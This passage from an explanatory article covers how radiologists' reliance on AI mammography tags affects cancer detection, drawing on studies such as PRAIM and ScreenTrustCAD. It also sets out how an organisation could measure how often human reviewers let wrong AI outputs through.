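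The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI-supported viewer, and some switched to other software for cases they expected to discuss with colleagues. If they switched after noticing something suspicious on a mammogram tagged as normal, any cancer would count towards the group without AI, making d look too high. But some radiologists in the group without AI had probably seen the tag in their list of cases, and in over half of the AI group only one of the two readers used the AI-supported viewer. Both would make d look too low.

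The recall figures are a further reason for caution. Among the women the tag covered, readers recalled 1.2% with AI and 1.1% without. If the tag had simply reassured readers, the rate with AI should have been lower. The groups differed later, in biopsies, with 5.3 per 10,000 women in the AI group and 8.0 in the other. The readers may have recalled the wrong women, doctors may have examined the recalled women differently, or the two groups may have been different from the start.

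Reading times don't settle this question. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. But normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway, and Eisemann and colleagues could not time the readings done without AI.

The July 2026 study provides even less evidence about incorrect AI output. It had no data on missed cancers. A breast imaging specialist also reviewed suspicious cases that the first radiologist had not recalled, so some of the gain may have come from a second expert. The lead author works for DeepHealth, which makes the software.

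### Is it reasonable to rely on an accurate AI?

A radiologist who pays less attention to mammograms with low AI scores may be using their time well, even if c rises as a result. Hall (2025), in *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, reports that 99.9% of the women whom one program scored as low risk had no cancer. Chen and colleagues, who conducted the study, concluded that radiologists can probably trust such results when women are screened annually. In the Norwegian analysis, the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores accounted for only 1.8% of the cancers found at screening.

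The 99.9% is less impressive than it sounds, because if 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, a program that cleared everyone would be right 99.4% of the time. PRAIM provides a better argument. At the average reading times in its AI group, one radiologist would need about 84 hours to find each cancer among the mammograms tagged as normal, and a little over one hour among the others. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the other group, instead of 17.6% more, and would have recalled 15% fewer women instead of 2.5% fewer.

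So a high c is not proof that a reviewer behaves badly, as Meyer and Kuchar's example also illustrated.

But someone who counts human review as an independent check in a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use) needs the true c, whatever the reason for it. Suppose they write that an AI misses 10% of cancers and that a radiologist catches 70% of those, leaving 3% undetected. If the 70% comes from radiologists working alone, and they catch only 40% with the AI's output in view, the true figure is 6%. The safety case would then be wrong by a factor of two, even if every radiologist behaved sensibly.

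Relying on the program is also reasonable only while it is as accurate as its users believe. When the NHS tried Google's program at 12 sites, the new data differed enough from the earlier data that the program's threshold needed resetting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Human review matters most after a change like this, but people may be slow to adjust, as the chess players in Liu's reanalysis were.

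An organisation that needs a more independent check can hide the AI's output from its readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that did this. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any examination that the AI scored above a set level went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. The radiologists' error rate on the AI's misses is then N, although some examinations are still hard for both the AI and the radiologists. However, the AI can no longer direct the radiologists' attention while they read.

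### How an organisation could measure its own c

Laboratory values can't replace measurements made with the organisation's own reviewers, cases and software. The most direct approach is to collect AI outputs that later proved wrong and count how often the reviewer let the error through, which gives c. Other reviewers then read the same cases without the AI's output, which gives N. The organisation has to mix these cases with ordinary ones so that the second group doesn't know the AI failed on them.

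Finding the errors is the hard part. If a system errs on 5% of cases, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about 100 errors. At the rate seen in PRAIM, it would take more than 400,000 tagged mammograms to collect 100 cancers that the program tagged as normal and radiologists found unaided. The true answers must also come from follow-up or an independent test. If the organisation treats the reviewer's decision as the truth, every error the reviewer accepted will look like a correct output, and c will appear to be zero.

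When real errors are so rare, an organisation can plant some. It can slip archived cases into reviewers' normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, and show them with wrong AI output. Using archived cases with known answers keeps the test from affecting current patients' care. The planted errors should be ones the program has actually made, shown with the scores it gave at the time. They should also be rare. Adding 100 to 10,000 cases raises the error rate reviewers experience by only about one percentage point. Showing some reviewers the same cases without AI output gives N. Reviewers should know that such tests take place, although this may make them a little more careful than usual.

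Logging disagreements takes less work. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises in AuntMinnieEurope that radiologists write one line each time they overrule the AI or it overrules them, so that after a year they can see where the program fails in their own department. The log can show which types of case need a proper test, but c can't be calculated from the log alone, because reviewers record nothing when they agree with a wrong output.

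If reviewers miss 50 of 100 wrong outputs, the estimate of c is 50%. With n wrong outputs, a simple 95% interval is

c ± 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n),

which here runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving its width takes about 400 wrong outputs. Misses and false alarms each need their own sample.

The formula treats the 100 decisions as independent. If five reviewers make 20 decisions each and differ noticeably in how readily they follow the AI, the sample contains less information than 100 independent decisions would. With a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same reviewer, it contains about as much as 34 independent decisions, and the interval widens to 33–67%. Spreading the same number of wrong outputs across more reviewers therefore gives a more precise estimate.

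Measuring the suggestion's own effect takes more data. Suppose a separate group of reviewers misses 30 of the same 100 errors without seeing any output. The difference between the groups is 20 percentage points, but even if all the decisions are independent, its interval runs from about 7 to 33 points. The dependence coefficient is 0.29, with a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.4.

A measured c can also go out of date when the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of one program gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for an older version. The errors that remain after an update may be harder or easier for people to catch. PRAIM's software was updated ten times in about 20 months, and three of those updates changed the AI models.

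Changes to the display can also affect how often reviewers correct errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, reviewers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first reading came from an AI or a person, and in 13.6% when they did not.
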